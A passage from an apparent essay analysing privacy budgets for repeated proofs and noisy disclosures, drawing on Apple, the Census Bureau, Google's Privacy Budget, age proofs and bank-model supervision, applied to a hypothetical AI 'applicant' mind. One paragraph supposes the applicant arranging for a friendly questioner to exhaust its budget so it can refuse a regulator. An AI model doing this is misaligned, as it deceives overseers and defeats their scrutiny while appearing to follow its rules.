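|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.8% | 16.4% | 6.4% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 13.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 5.0 |

Anshumaan and colleagues summarise this as a four- to fivefold difference after 16 queries at every privacy level, though at the strictest level the difference in their figures is 3.6-fold. When the service aimed all 16 queries at a single root, with ε at 0.1 and no knowledge of the population, its error fell to 5.9% with fresh noise and stayed at 22.4% with reused roots.

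These tests probably understate the danger of fresh noise, because the simulated service only repeated direct questions. Questions about derived values can reveal more. For example, if x lies between 1 and 100, the agent might also release 1/x with noise scaled to the range of 1/x. Moving x from 1 to 2 covers about 1% of its range, but it moves 1/x from 1 to 0.5, about half of its range, so noise that would easily hide the change in x can't hide the change in 1/x. For x close to 1, the privacy loss can be about 100 times what the nominal ε would imply. Many medical formulas involve division or other nonlinear relationships.

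### What reuse costs

Reusing the roots also made the diagnoses more accurate. With ε at 0.1 and two queries per root before the final request, the medical index the service calculated was off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% under fresh noise. Patients ended up in the wrong risk class 7.0% of the time instead of 15.7%.

Anshumaan and colleagues describe a double advantage, in which extra questions improve RootGuard's accuracy and weaken only the other policy's privacy. But they measured the two benefits under different conditions. In the reconstruction tests, both policies started with the same noise on each root. In the accuracy tests, the agent knew how long the conversation would be and divided the whole conversation's budget among the roots at the start. Each root therefore got 2.25 to 2.5 times as much ε on average, and correspondingly less noise. The agent also gave more to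 the roots that mattered most to the formula.

A more accurate root helps the service both make the diagnosis and reconstruct the value. In the table, the service's error is 2.9% when a root is released once at ε = 0.5, slightly less than the 3.2% it reaches after 16 queries with fresh noise at ε = 0.1. Reusing the root stops the leak from growing, but an agent that uses all the privacy budget it saves to make the root more accurate may reveal about as much in its first message as it would have through repeated queries. To gain privacy, it has to leave some of that budget unused.

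The study's largest experiment tested whether the accuracy results hold when a language model acts as the patient's agent. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, played this role in 21,600 sessions covering the eight formulas with 100 patients each, three ways of adding noise, three conversation lengths and three levels of ε. The average errors closely matched the simulation (7.6% and 22.2% in the case just described), and the service's software could read every reply the agent sent. The researchers did not repeat the reconstruction tests in these sessions, so the fourfold and fivefold differences come from the simulation alone. They also assumed that the agent recognises every private value, which a real agent might not.

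The applicant could treat its reservation price as a root. At ε = 0.1 per unit of price, the noisy figure would be off by about 20 on average. Sixteen members could average their figures and be off by less than 6 if each received a figure with fresh noise, but they would learn nothing from comparing figures if they all received the same one. The applicant could also commit to the noisy price and prove that each later answer follows from it. Any number of these proofs would be safe, because they would reveal only consequences of a price that everyone already had.

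The roots of a whole mind are harder to identify. If they are its weights, enough noise to hide them might ruin the mind's behaviour. If they are the results of 1,000 tests, reusing them is equivalent to using the list of randomised attitudes described earlier, which makes the errors in every total larger. A question that none of the tests covers needs a new root, which uses more of the budget.

### Searching a person's memory

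People can't hand over their internal states, but their bodies react to what they know. In a concealed information test, an examiner names several possible answers to a question, only one of which is correct, and measures the person's reaction to each. If the question is where a murderer left the victim's body, an innocent suspect should react to the real place about the same way as to the others. Someone who knows the answer tends to sweat slightly more and breathe less when they hear it.

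Examiners normally know the correct option and want to find out whether the suspect knows it too. In a searching test, the examiner doesn't know it and treats the strongest reaction as a clue. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives the example of a missing woman. The examiner asks the suspect whether she is in City A, City B and so on, and if the suspect reacts differently to City C, the police can concentrate their search there. Japanese police sometimes use the test this way, according to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*.

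In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach* (2013), Meijer, Bente and colleagues tried a searching test, in which each question depended on the reactions to the previous one. Twenty groups of five students each planned an imaginary terrorist attack by choosing one of five countries, one of five cities in that country, and one of five streets in that city, which gave 125 possible locations. The researchers read out the five countries while measuring each student's skin conductance, a sign of sweating. If the group's average reaction to one country was strong enough, they moved on to its cities, and then to the streets of one city.

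They identified the right country for 19 of the 20 groups, the right city for 13 and the right street for seven. So they found the full location for 35% of the groups, while a blind guess would be right less than 1% of the time. They named a wrong location for four groups and reached no decision for the other nine.

In two groups the researchers settled on the wrong city, so none of the streets they asked about next could be correct. Both times, one of those streets still produced a reaction strong enough to count as an answer.

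Averaging over five students raised the typical reaction to the right country from 1.12 to 2.70 standard deviations above the level expected from somebody who knew nothing. All five shared the same secret, and their other reactions mostly cancelled out. A service that collects many answers with fresh noise benefits for the same reason.

Tests on individuals have given mixed results. In an earlier study described by Meijer and colleagues, Meixner and Rosenfeld used brain waves to look for the bomb type, place and date that each of 12 participants had chosen. They found 21 of the 36 details and made no false identifications. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, cite work by Breska and colleagues among the studies that successfully extracted information. In their own experiment, participants watched a dot move along a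 road on a map, and about half of them knew where on the road a fictitious bomb was. After one pass of the dot, searching the quarter of the route around an informed person's strongest skin reaction would have found the bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

A single reaction is weak evidence even in the ordinary test, where the examiner knows what to look for. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites an average effect of 1.55 standard deviations for skin conductance in laboratory studies. If reactions follow a bell curve, a person who knows the secret would react more strongly than one who doesn't about 86% of the time.

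These tests differ from the applicant's situation because the participants never agreed to answer. The experimenters told them to hide what they knew, and Meijer's students moved a slider to "no" for every option. In proof terms, this is protocol leakage, because the participants' bodily reactions revealed the secret even though their answers did not. The nearest equivalent for a digital mind is a proof whose timing depends on private data, which engineers can fix. People have no comparable remedy, though some try to disguise their reactions.

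### If the answers had been proved

Proved answers would help most in the search for a specific secret. Seven yes-or-no proofs can pick one location out of 125. Meijer's researchers presented the options about 34 times to a typical group that reached the last question, and they still failed more often than they succeeded. Proved answers would also have stopped mistakes from spreading to later questions. If a group had been required to prove whether its target was among the five streets, the researchers would have learned at once that they had the wrong city.

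Kaneko and Baldwin's bound can't hold for exact answers. At one bit per query, their formula calls for ten queries to bring the chance of error down to one in a thousand, but one exact answer settles a yes-or-no fact with no error. An applicant that used the formula to plan its proofs would think it had ten questions to spare when it had none.

The scrambled and unscrambled versions of a last layer give identical outputs, so outputs alone can't distinguish them. A test on a committed state can read the weights directly and check, for example, whether a particular one is positive. Symmetry would then no longer protect the layer, but the number of questions needed to copy it still would. The last layer of LLaMA 7B contains about 2.1 billion bits, which would cost about $134 million to collect at the earlier price per proof. Carlini and colleagues extracted ada's last layer for about $4 because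 their queries were cheap and returned numerical scores, which carry far more information than a yes or a no.

Certainty improves prediction less. In the earlier example, an insurer that saw proofs of three cautious attitudes could expect to predict 87 of the other 97 correctly. If the applicant had only stated the three attitudes, and each statement had a 70% chance of being true, the insurer would be 88% sure that the applicant was cautious and could expect to predict 78 correctly. Proof adds nine correct predictions. The remaining ten errors come from attitudes that don't match the applicant's temperament, and certainty about the first three can't correct them.

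## Budgets and repeated proofs in working systems

Proof removes doubt about the answers, so the applicant for the fund can protect itself only by limiting them. Differential privacy provides a way to track the total privacy loss, but somebody must choose the size of the budget, decide when (if ever) it renews, and divide it among the people who want answers. Apple, the US Census Bureau and Google have faced these decisions with data about people.

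### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data from its customers' devices. The device adds noise to each item before sending it, so Apple never receives the true version. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that this still needs a budget because the noise has a slight bias, so many observations of one person could in theory reveal something about their activity. Apple therefore sets ε for each contribution and strictly limits how many a device makes.

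Apple chose the figures and did not announce them with the system. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found them by decompiling the software, editing its configuration files and watching what changed. Version 10.12.3 allowed the following:

| Data | ε per report | Reports per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
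| New words typed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup searches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The app-link feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. The maximum was 14 on iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word a day.

The software added to each person's budget every day, and any unused part rolled over. Somebody who typed no emoji for 20 days could then use up 20 days' budget in two days. Over a year, the total ε across the four kinds of data could reach 5,840. In the worst case, a total of 10 is enough to turn a 1% suspicion into near certainty, so a budget that renews every day soon limits very little.

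Adding up the privacy loss from every report exaggerates the danger to any single fact. A word that someone types once appears in at most one report, and reports about other words reveal little about it. A steady habit is more exposed. If a device answers the same yes-or-no question every day at ε = 1, with fresh noise, each answer is right 73% of the time, but the majority of 31 answers is right more than 99% of the time.

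The software also reduced the balance by one for each report, whether the report's ε was 1 or 2. Tang and colleagues found that in a test version of iOS 11, Apple had raised the ε for each emoji report from 1 to 2 and the number of emoji reports allowed at a time from one to ten. These changes raised the total ε allowed for emoji from 1 to 20. New data about Safari, Apple's web browser, added at least another 10, so the daily total rose by at least 29. Tang and colleagues complained that Apple could make such changes without anyone's knowledge or consent. They also saw the balance jump twice in six months for reasons they couldn't establish.

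According to Wired, Apple replied that people had opted in and disputed how far it could link any data to a particular user. Linking matters because losses add up only for someone who can tell which reports came from the same person. Apple says it removes device identifiers and drops IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The digital-rights group Access Now welcomed those protections but noted that nothing in Apple's later white paper refuted the finding that the loss has no long-run limit. The group argues that a privacy budget has to be permanent to mean anything, and that anyone who has used it up should never be able to ask about the same data again.

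The applicant couldn't use Apple's defence. Its questioners know whom they are questioning, and its commitment ties every proof to the same state.

### The 2020 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020 after its own researchers had attacked the 2010 tables. A committee of senior Bureau officials set the privacy budget, which the Bureau published. For the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, the committee chose a total ε of 19.61 in June 2021, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Earlier test releases had used 4.5 and then 12.2, and the Bureau raised the budget after users of the test data complained about errors. Alabama had sued to stop the use of noise, but a federal court refused to block it, and the Bureau released the tables that August.

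The Bureau added Gaussian noise, for which a single ε is a poor summary. An ε of 17.14 would, in the worst case, let a 1% suspicion grow to more than 99.99%. In the units of Gaussian differential privacy, the budget for data about people corresponds to a μ of about 2.26. At that level, someone who knew every other person's record and was undecided between two possible records for you could pick the right one at most about 87% of the time. That is weak protection against such a well-informed attacker, though most real attackers would know far less.

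The budget of 19.61 didn't cover the whole census. The Bureau published the total population of each state and the number of homes in each block exactly, and an exact answer has no finite ε. The Bureau also set aside further budget for the more detailed tables it published in 2023.

In both cases, the organisation that wanted accurate answers also set the budget, and the budget grew. An applicant that let the fund's members set its disclosure budget should probably expect it to grow too. The applicant would also have its own reason to give in, because it wants the job.

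### Google's Privacy Budget

A website can often recognise a returning browser by its screen size, language, fonts and other settings. Engineers call this fingerprinting because the combination can be unique even when each setting is common. Google's Chrome team proposed to limit it with a Privacy Budget counted in bits. The browser would estimate how much each setting reveals and keep a running total for each site. Once a site had used up its budget, it would get errors or vaguer answers.

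Google did not say how large the budget should be. Rescorla (2021) tried to work it out in *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget*, an analysis from Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox. There are roughly 2³² internet users, so 32 bits could single out any of them. Hiding each user in a crowd of at least 256 would lower the limit by 8 bits, to 24. Even the 24-bit limit assumes that fingerprints are evenly spread, which they aren't.

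It is hard to tell when a site has used 24 bits. Rescorla lists estimates for seven items that a browser reveals in an ordinary request, before the site asks for anything, and they add up to 25.7 bits. Yet common estimates for a browser's entire fingerprint are only 18 to 20 bits. The sum is too high because the items overlap. For example, a screen's width largely predicts its height, so adding the bits for both counts much of the same information twice.

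To deduct the right amount from the budget, the browser would need to know how often every combination of settings occurs. Rescorla points out that a table of these frequencies would be enormous and might contain sensitive information, and that Google would have to fingerprint its users to compile it.

It is also hard to set how much of the budget a single setting should use. A fixed amount is too high for common values and too low for rare ones. If rare values use more, a site may work for most visitors and fail for those with unusual computers. When the budget runs out would then also depend on the private values, so the refusals would not be simulatable.

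A tracker can also use the budget to mark a browser. Suppose there are 20 settings worth one bit each and a budget of ten bits. On the first visit, the tracker picks ten settings at random and reads them. On later visits those ten still work and the other ten fail, so the tracker can recognise the browser by which ones work. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten settings out of 20, so a budget of ten bits yields about 17.5 bits of identification. Hiding the failures would help, but some features can't fail without anyone noticing. Digiday reports that when someone asked at a standards meeting whether Chrome would show error messages, a Google employee replied, "I don't know what that would look like."

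When Rescorla wrote, the proposal consisted of an explainer and a list of frequently asked questions. Google never turned it into a working limit in Chrome. It was part of a larger programme, Privacy Sandbox. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. According to Winaero (2025), Google dropped many of the programme's features in 2025, citing industry feedback and limited adoption. One of them would have hidden users' IP addresses. Rescorla had warned that an IP address often identifies a user by itself, so a fingerprinting budget would do little without that protection. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik says Google had already relaxed its protections against fingerprinting that February.

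Rescorla preferred to give websites less information in the first place, by removing revealing features and designing new ones more carefully, and to block sites caught abusing the features that remained. The applicant could similarly reveal less by answering only about price thresholds that are multiples of 64.

### Spending a budget that others need

A web page usually runs code from several companies, so the designers of a Privacy Budget had to decide whether all that code should share one budget. Separate budgets would not work, because the page could split its queries among them and combine the results. Rescorla credits this point to Snyder and Livshits, in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*. But with a shared budget, an advertiser's code can use up the whole budget before the site's own code requests anything. A video-call feature might then stop working. Because scripts don't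 always load in the same order, the feature might work again the next day, which would make the fault very hard to find.

Advertising measurement raises the same problem. An advertiser wants to know how many people saw its advertisement and later bought the product. In the usual private design, each person's browser remembers which advertisements it showed and produces an encrypted report when the person buys something. A server combines many people's reports, adds noise and gives the advertiser only the total. Each report uses some of that person's privacy budget.

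Google built two such systems, Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation, and let advertising companies choose an ε of up to 64 during testing. Briefly's *Google kills its cookie killer* lists both as retired. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has drafted a replacement in which the browser keeps a separate budget for each website and each week of data.

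Separate budgets stop one shop from using up another's, but a company with 100 websites would have 100 budgets. A browser can prevent this by adding a cap across all sites, but then one company can again use up what others need. Suppose each site may use an ε of 1 a week and the cap is 8. A company that owns eight sites can redirect a visitor through all of them on Monday morning and use up the cap. Its competitors then learn nothing about that visitor's purchases for the rest of the week, so the company may have a commercial reason to do this even if it doesn't want the data.

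The browser could limit how much of the cap a single visit can use up. This slows the attack, but it may also restrict a legitimate site that works with many advertisers.

The applicant's budget could run out in the same way. If the insurer asks many questions first, there may be no budget left for the regulator's question about the seventh bank. An applicant with something to hide could arrange this deliberately by having a friendly questioner ask about harmless attitudes until the budget was gone. The applicant could then refuse the regulator while still following its own published rule.

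Reserving a share for each questioner prevents both problems. If the members, the insurer and the regulator each get a third, none of them can use the others' shares, and pooling their answers doesn't take them over the total. But each gets less accurate answers than it would if it were the only questioner. The applicant also has to know in advance who its questioners will be, because a newcomer would have to take a share from somebody else.

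### Proving an age twice

Budgets like these are still rare for zero-knowledge proofs, even where people may have to give the same proof repeatedly. The clearest case is proof of age, which more and more websites must ask for by law.

Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, research from the browser company Brave, warn that zero-knowledge proofs of age can reveal more over time than any one does alone. In their example, someone proves that they are between 20 and 22, then two months later that they are over 21. They say the two proofs together disclose a narrow interval for the person's exact date of birth.

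The interval in that example isn't very narrow. The first proof allows any birth date in a 24-month period. A proof of being over 21 two months later excludes only people who were younger than 20 years and 10 months at the time of the first proof, which removes ten months and leaves 14. The dangerous pair is "not yet 21" followed by "over 21", as with the customer who bought a youth ticket, because two such proofs made two months apart place the birth date within a two-month period.

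A website can learn this without a proof that the customer is *under* 21. Suppose a customer tries to enter every week but can't prove they are at least 21 until one Tuesday. The site can learn nearly as much from the failed attempts as from a proof of being under 21, so it can infer that the customer's birthday fell within the last week. The inference could be wrong, for example if the customer had only just installed the software, but it would usually be right.

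The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs for privacy. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), a person who has proved that they are over 18 doesn't need to prove it again, because they will always be over 18. A second proof would also give the site no new information about their age. The advice saves trouble, but it doesn't help someone who keeps trying before their 18th birthday.

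The draft's main protection against combining proofs is unlinkability, which means two websites can't tell that their proofs came from the same person. A digital credential can break this if it contains a public key, because both sites would see the same key. The draft's solution is for a person's digital wallet to collect a batch of credentials with different keys and use each only once. Alternatively, the wallet can keep one secret number and prove in zero knowledge that it holds the number, which gives the sites nothing to compare.

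This defends against statement leakage. If one site knows that somebody is under 21 and another knows that somebody is over 21, neither can work out a birthday unless it knows that both statements are about the same person. But the draft requires unlinkability only between different verifiers. A single website can use a customer's account to connect the proofs that the customer gives it.

The draft gives the example of Alice, who is 12 and gets her uncle Bob to supply a proof of age for her. To prevent this, the proof has to include an identifier that lets the website recognise its user. The same identifier also lets the website link everything Alice proves later.

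The draft lists 14 privacy requirements. Under them, a verifier must ask only for what it needs, let people refuse, and delete statements it no longer needs. None limits what a person reveals over a series of requests. Celi and colleagues want wallets to show people their cumulative privacy loss. That would at least warn them, although the wallet would have to assume something about which sites share data.

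Unlinkability wouldn't help the applicant much, because it is applying for a particular job under its own name. The regulator would learn nothing about the applicant from a proof that might have come from any mind.

### Forty bits a year from a bank

A prototype for bank supervision from August 2026 is closer to the applicant's case because the questions concern a model that makes decisions. American banks have to show supervisors that their lending models are accurate and fair. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would let a bank prove this without handing over the model or its customers' records.

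Uddin and colleagues recognise that many proofs reveal more than one proof does. They reason that each pass or fail conveys at most one bit, so ten tests a quarter convey at most 40 bits a year. They consider this far too little to rebuild even a fairly small model.

Their own model is small enough to test that claim. It predicts whether a bank will approve a mortgage from four features: income, loan size, the borrower's debt relative to income, and the loan's size relative to the home's value. With a constant term, it has about five parameters. Forty well-chosen bits could provide eight bits for each parameter, enough to distinguish 256 values. If a parameter were known to lie between −4 and 4, eight bits would locate it to within about 0.016. That precision would probably be enough to predict most of the model's decisions.

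A supervisor who asked ordinary questions would learn much less. If everyone is 95% sure that the bank will pass a test, the result conveys only 0.29 bits on average. Forty such tests convey at most about 11.5 bits, or 2.3 per parameter. At 99%, the total falls to about 3.2 bits. But the supervisor sets the thresholds, and could search for the exact fairness value by lowering the threshold after each pass and raising it after each fail, halving the range each time, as the members did with the applicant's price. So 40 bits may be harmless if the thresholds stay fixed, but not if the supervisor can adapt them.

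Uddin and colleagues' discussion of correlation is also confusing. They suggest that someone who saw all 40 results together could extract more than 40 bits, because the same model determines them all. They then say that correlated bits carry less than one bit each, and that 40 is an upper bound. The upper bound is right, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit however the results are related, and correlation can only lower the total.

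The remark still has some truth behind it, because two answers together can reveal far more about a particular secret than the sum of what each reveals alone. For example, the totals 612 and 611 together exposed attitude 417. All 40 bits may concern the one fact the bank most wanted to hide.

The more serious problem is that the prototype publishes numbers instead of passes and fails. It divides 32,768 loan applications into 32 groups of 1,024. For the fairness test, it publishes four counts for each group, which anyone can add up to get the model's approval gap between white and nonwhite applicants. A count between 0 and 1,024 can carry about ten bits, so the four counts for one group could carry about 40 bits, as much as the estimate for the whole year, and there are 32 groups. In practice they carry less, partly because the sampling rule fixes how many people of each race are in a group.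 For a test of how well the model's predicted probabilities match real outcomes, the prototype publishes 30 numbers per group, or 960 in all.

In the experiment, the loan records were public and a published rule selected the rows. An outsider could search for five parameters that reproduce the published counts on those rows. Nobody seems to have tried this, but there are many more counts than parameters, so the search would probably find parameters close to the model's.

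The extra disclosure came from fixing an overflow problem. Uddin and colleagues first tried to add up all the applications inside one proof, but the numbers overflowed, and with 8,192 real applications the result was wrong by 98%. They fixed this by splitting the data into small groups and adding the counts in public. Using fewer applications would reveal less but make the test much weaker. In simulations with a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, a test on 32,768 applications detected a true gap of 7 points 89% of the time, while one on 1,024 detected it only 13% of the time.

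One group also produced an accidental example of protocol leakage. Its proof repeatedly failed to finish within five minutes, while the others took about four seconds. The cause was one application with an implausibly large loan-to-value figure, probably a placeholder code. A supervisor waiting for the proof would have learned that this group contained something unusual. The researchers fixed the fault by limiting extreme values before sampling.

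The model failed both tests that Uddin and colleagues ran. If people had been 95% sure of a pass, a fail would convey 4.3 bits. The sample reports also include the measured values: an approval gap of 0.06243 and a prediction error of 0.334, both against an illustrative limit of 0.05. Uddin and colleagues write that a future version that published such values would need differential privacy and a running total of ε, but the version they built already publishes them without either.

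## A disclosure budget for a mind that changes and can be copied

A bank can freeze a lending model while supervisors examine it, but the applicant for the fund keeps learning while people question it. Whoever runs the applicant can also copy it, so its disclosure budget would have to cover many versions of one mind, some running at the same time.

No published scheme appears to budget disclosures about a mind. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of devices that read brain signals, calls for limiting how much mental content such devices expose over time, but it treats mental privacy as an open issue. Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich (2026), in *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy*, define a right to stop others from knowing what one believes. Their definition contains no quantities, so another person either knows a belief or doesn't. A budget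 for the applicant therefore has to use methods from work on databases, web browsers and software agents, which nobody seems to have tested on a mind.

### A budget for private files

*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working scheme, built for people who let a cloud-based AI model plan tasks on their computers. Instead of the files themselves, the model receives a description made of fields from a fixed list, such as a file's type and its role in the project. The first time software on the user's computer discloses a field, it adds to the file's total half a unit for the type, 2 units for the role, or 3 for each link to another file. The software withholds any field that would take a file over its limit.

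To show why a limit is necessary, Yu and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to match a description to one of 15 known files. Random guesses were right 6.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 33.5% when the attacker knew the type, 78.6% when the attacker also knew the role, and 94.1% with the full description. The type and role together use only 2.5 units of the budget, so any budget that allows both lets the attacker identify the file in most cases. Yu and colleagues present the budget as a practical rule and don't claim an information-theoretic guarantee.

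They also ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. The session used up the budgets in all ten kinds of task, and the software excluded eight objects. The average quality of the plans barely fell, from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on coding tasks, which repeatedly used the same objects, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520. The applicant should expect a similar drop, since its questioners will keep asking about the same few subjects.

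### What to protect

A mind doesn't come divided into files. The applicant could protect single memories and attitudes, traits that affect many of them, or whole topics.

Protecting beliefs one at a time leaves a gap, which Pasetto and colleagues illustrate with a woman called Alice. She believes that this year is warmer than last year. She also believes that if this is true and last year was too cold, then climate change is acceptable. The law forbids an immersive platform from forcing a view on her about whether climate change is acceptable. The platform reads her other beliefs and steers her into thinking that last year was too cold, and she then reaches the protected conclusion herself. A program that checked only for direct coercion on that conclusion would miss the harm.

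Their example is about influence, but the same reasoning applies to disclosure. If Alice proved that she held the other three beliefs, anyone who expected her to reason consistently would know the fourth.

Protecting a topic closes this gap. The applicant could define a topic as everything that bears on its dealings with banks, and count any answer that shifts a questioner's estimate of anything in it against the budget. But the budget for a topic runs out much sooner, because the privacy loss grows with the number of linked attitudes. To keep the total ε at 1 for a trait that affects 100 attitudes, the applicant can allow only 0.01 for each, and the noise in a single total then has a standard deviation of about 141. The applicant would probably do best to define a few narrow topics covering the things whose disclosure would harm it most, and to protect single attitudes elsewhere.

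### One account for all questioners

Giving the members, the insurer and the regulator separate accounts is safe only if they don't share answers. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a budgeting design for advertising measurement, proves that the budgets of colluding questioners add up, and that each budget may count double if the questioners also use one another's public data. *DProvDB* (2023), a database system, limits the privacy loss both for each analyst and for all analysts together. It considers analysts who are legally forbidden to share answers, but the applicant's questioners may not be.

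Separate accounts can fail even when nobody shares anything. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Big Bird*, proved this for systems in which new data depend on earlier answers. A mind that remembers its interviews is such a system. Suppose that 100 lenders each get one randomised answer about attitude 417 at ε = 0.1, and that each offers the applicant a contract only if the answer is yes. A regulator then asks the applicant to prove how many offers it received. If the count is above 50, the attitude is probably a yes, and a regulator that started out undecided would guess correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 52.5% from one answer at ε = 0.1. Because the regulator never asked about attitude 417, its account would show no privacy loss for that attitude.

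Tholoniat and colleagues showed that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of questioners. Adding a shared cap doesn't fix the separate guarantees, because whether one questioner gets an answer then depends on what the others asked, and their questions may depend on what they learned. The researchers recommend treating the joint limit as the real guarantee. The draft web standard for advertising measurement now describes the weakness of separate guarantees.

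A joint account need not charge three times when three people ask the same question. Suppose the applicant trusts the regulator with a total at ε = 0.5, the insurer at 0.2 and the members at 0.1. With independent noise, the three answers cost 0.8 if the recipients pool them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, link the noise so that they cost only 0.5, the largest of the three:

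1. The applicant adds noise to the true total to get the regulator's figure.
2. It adds more noise to the regulator's figure to get the insurer's.
3. It adds more noise to the insurer's figure to get the members'.

The vaguer figures add nothing about the applicant to what the regulator's figure already reveals, so pooling them doesn't help. Each recipient still gets a figure as accurate as if nobody else had asked. With Laplace noise, the rule for step 2 is to add nothing with probability (0.2/0.5)², or 16%, and otherwise to add fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.2. Wang and colleagues found a similar rule for a kind of noise that suits whole-number counts, and proved that no such rule exists for discrete Gaussian noise.

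### Ten copies with ten budgets

Copies of a mind share its secrets. Suppose the applicant holds a 100-bit password and has a budget of 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no proofs leave 2⁹⁰ possibilities, far too many to search. But if somebody makes ten copies, each with its own 10-bit budget, a questioner can ask one copy to prove the values of bits 1 to 10, another to prove bits 11 to 20, and so on. Every copy stays within its budget, but together they reveal the whole password.

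ε also adds up across copies. Ten copies that each allow a total ε of 1 together allow 10, which in the worst case raises a 1% suspicion to 99.6%.

The operator could divide the budget whenever it copies the mind, giving each of the ten copies 1 bit. The copies would then never need to communicate, but copies of copies would soon have almost no budget. Division also depends on the honesty of whoever makes the copy, because a hosting company that secretly restores a snapshot also restores the budget the mind had when the snapshot was taken.

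A single ledger outside all the copies would avoid this problem if no copy could produce a proof without it. For example, designers could split the secret that opens the mind's commitment between the mind and the ledger's keeper, so that both had to take part in every proof. A copy made in secret could still answer questions, but it couldn't prove its answers without the keeper.

Copies can save budget by all giving the same noisy answer, as an agent does when it reuses its noisy roots. But they have to reuse the answer and not just the noise. Suppose two copies have diverged, so that one now has 612 yeses and the other 620. If both add the same noise of −5, they report 607 and 615. Anyone who subtracts one figure from the other learns that the true counts differ by exactly 8.

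Drifting apart also protects the copies less than one might expect. Suppose each of the ten copies independently reverses 10% of its attitudes in a year. One copy's exact answer about attitude 417 still matches another copy's attitude 82% of the time. If nine copies answer, the majority answer matches the attitude they held before they split 99.9% of the time, and the tenth copy's present attitude 90% of the time.

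Questions about anything formed before the split should therefore count against one budget shared by all the copies, and questions about what a copy learns afterwards should count against that copy's own budget. Even the separate budgets need some caution, because copies with the same character may draw the same lessons from different experiences.

### When old answers go out of date

An earlier version of a mind is much like another copy of it, so the same reasoning applies. When the budget may refill depends on how well an old answer predicts the mind's present state.

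Suppose a mood is either good or bad and has a 20% chance of reversing each day. After a week, an exact answer about it matches the current mood only 51.4% of the time and conveys less than a thousandth of a bit about it, so the applicant could safely allow a new question about its mood every week. If a trait instead has a 1% chance of reversing each year, a ten-year-old answer is still right 91% of the time and conveys more than half a bit, so the budget for that trait should hardly refill in a decade.

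The weekly budgets in the draft web standard follow a stricter rule. The browser opens a new budget each week because there are new data to protect, and it never refills an old one. This matters for a mind too, because what the applicant felt on the day it made a disastrous loan could remain sensitive for years. Questions about that day should draw only on what remains of that day's budget.

A separate privacy budget for each week doesn't protect anything that lasts, just as Apple's daily budget didn't protect steady habits. If an applicant gives one freshly randomised answer a week about a lasting attitude, at ε = 1 each, the privacy loss adds up to ε = 52 in a year. Someone therefore has to decide which contents are lasting before setting the budgets, and the applicant may not know which of its own are.

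A mind can also make an old answer useless by deliberately changing the content the answer was about. This works well for a password, but it is harder for a reservation price, which reflects what the job is worth to the applicant, and harder still for a loyalty.

### Storing a secret in a new form

Leakage-resilient cryptography protects keys in devices that leak a little information each time they run, for example through their power consumption. It changes how the device stores a key without changing the key itself. If the stored form changes often enough, an attacker can't combine new leaks with old ones.

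*Leakage-Resilient Computation via Matrix Refreshing* (Dziembowski and Faust, 2026) splits a secret bit s between two parts of a device. One part stores a row of bits ℓ and the other a column of bits r, chosen at random so that multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives s. All arithmetic is modulo 2. To refresh the secret, the device picks a random invertible matrix M and replaces ℓ with ℓM and r with M⁻¹r. The product is still s because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The device then erases M and the old values.

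For example, ℓ = (1, 0, 1) and r = (1, 1, 0) give 1·1 + 0·1 + 1·0 = 1. One possible M adds the first bit of ℓ to its second bit, so ℓ becomes (1, 1, 1). Its inverse adds the second bit of r to its first bit, so r becomes (0, 1, 0). The product is still 1.

Suppose each part leaks at most λ bits per refresh and stores n bits. Dziembowski and Faust proved that after T refreshes, everything that has leaked looks almost the same whether s is 0 or 1. The statistical distance between the two cases is at most a constant times

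T·2^(6λ − n/9).

With 900-bit parts that leak one bit per refresh, a million refreshes give a constant times about 2⁻⁷⁴, although each part has leaked a million bits in total. The refresh method matters, because an older and more obvious one, which adds suitable random values to each part, lets an attacker recover the secret after n refreshes.

The theorem assumes that each leak comes from only one part. Dziembowski and Faust note that for some programs, a single bit computed from the whole state is enough to break security. A proof about the applicant's loyalty is a bit computed from that whole secret. The method doesn't try to hide such bits, because it treats the device's intended outputs as public. A truthful answer to "Are you loyal to the seventh bank?" would still be yes, however often the applicant re-encoded a loyalty to that bank.

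Refreshing would still help against protocol leakage, for example if a hosting company measured how much power the applicant's processor used. It suits a signing key especially well, because nobody needs to ask questions about the key and its signatures don't reveal it.

### Ways to spend less

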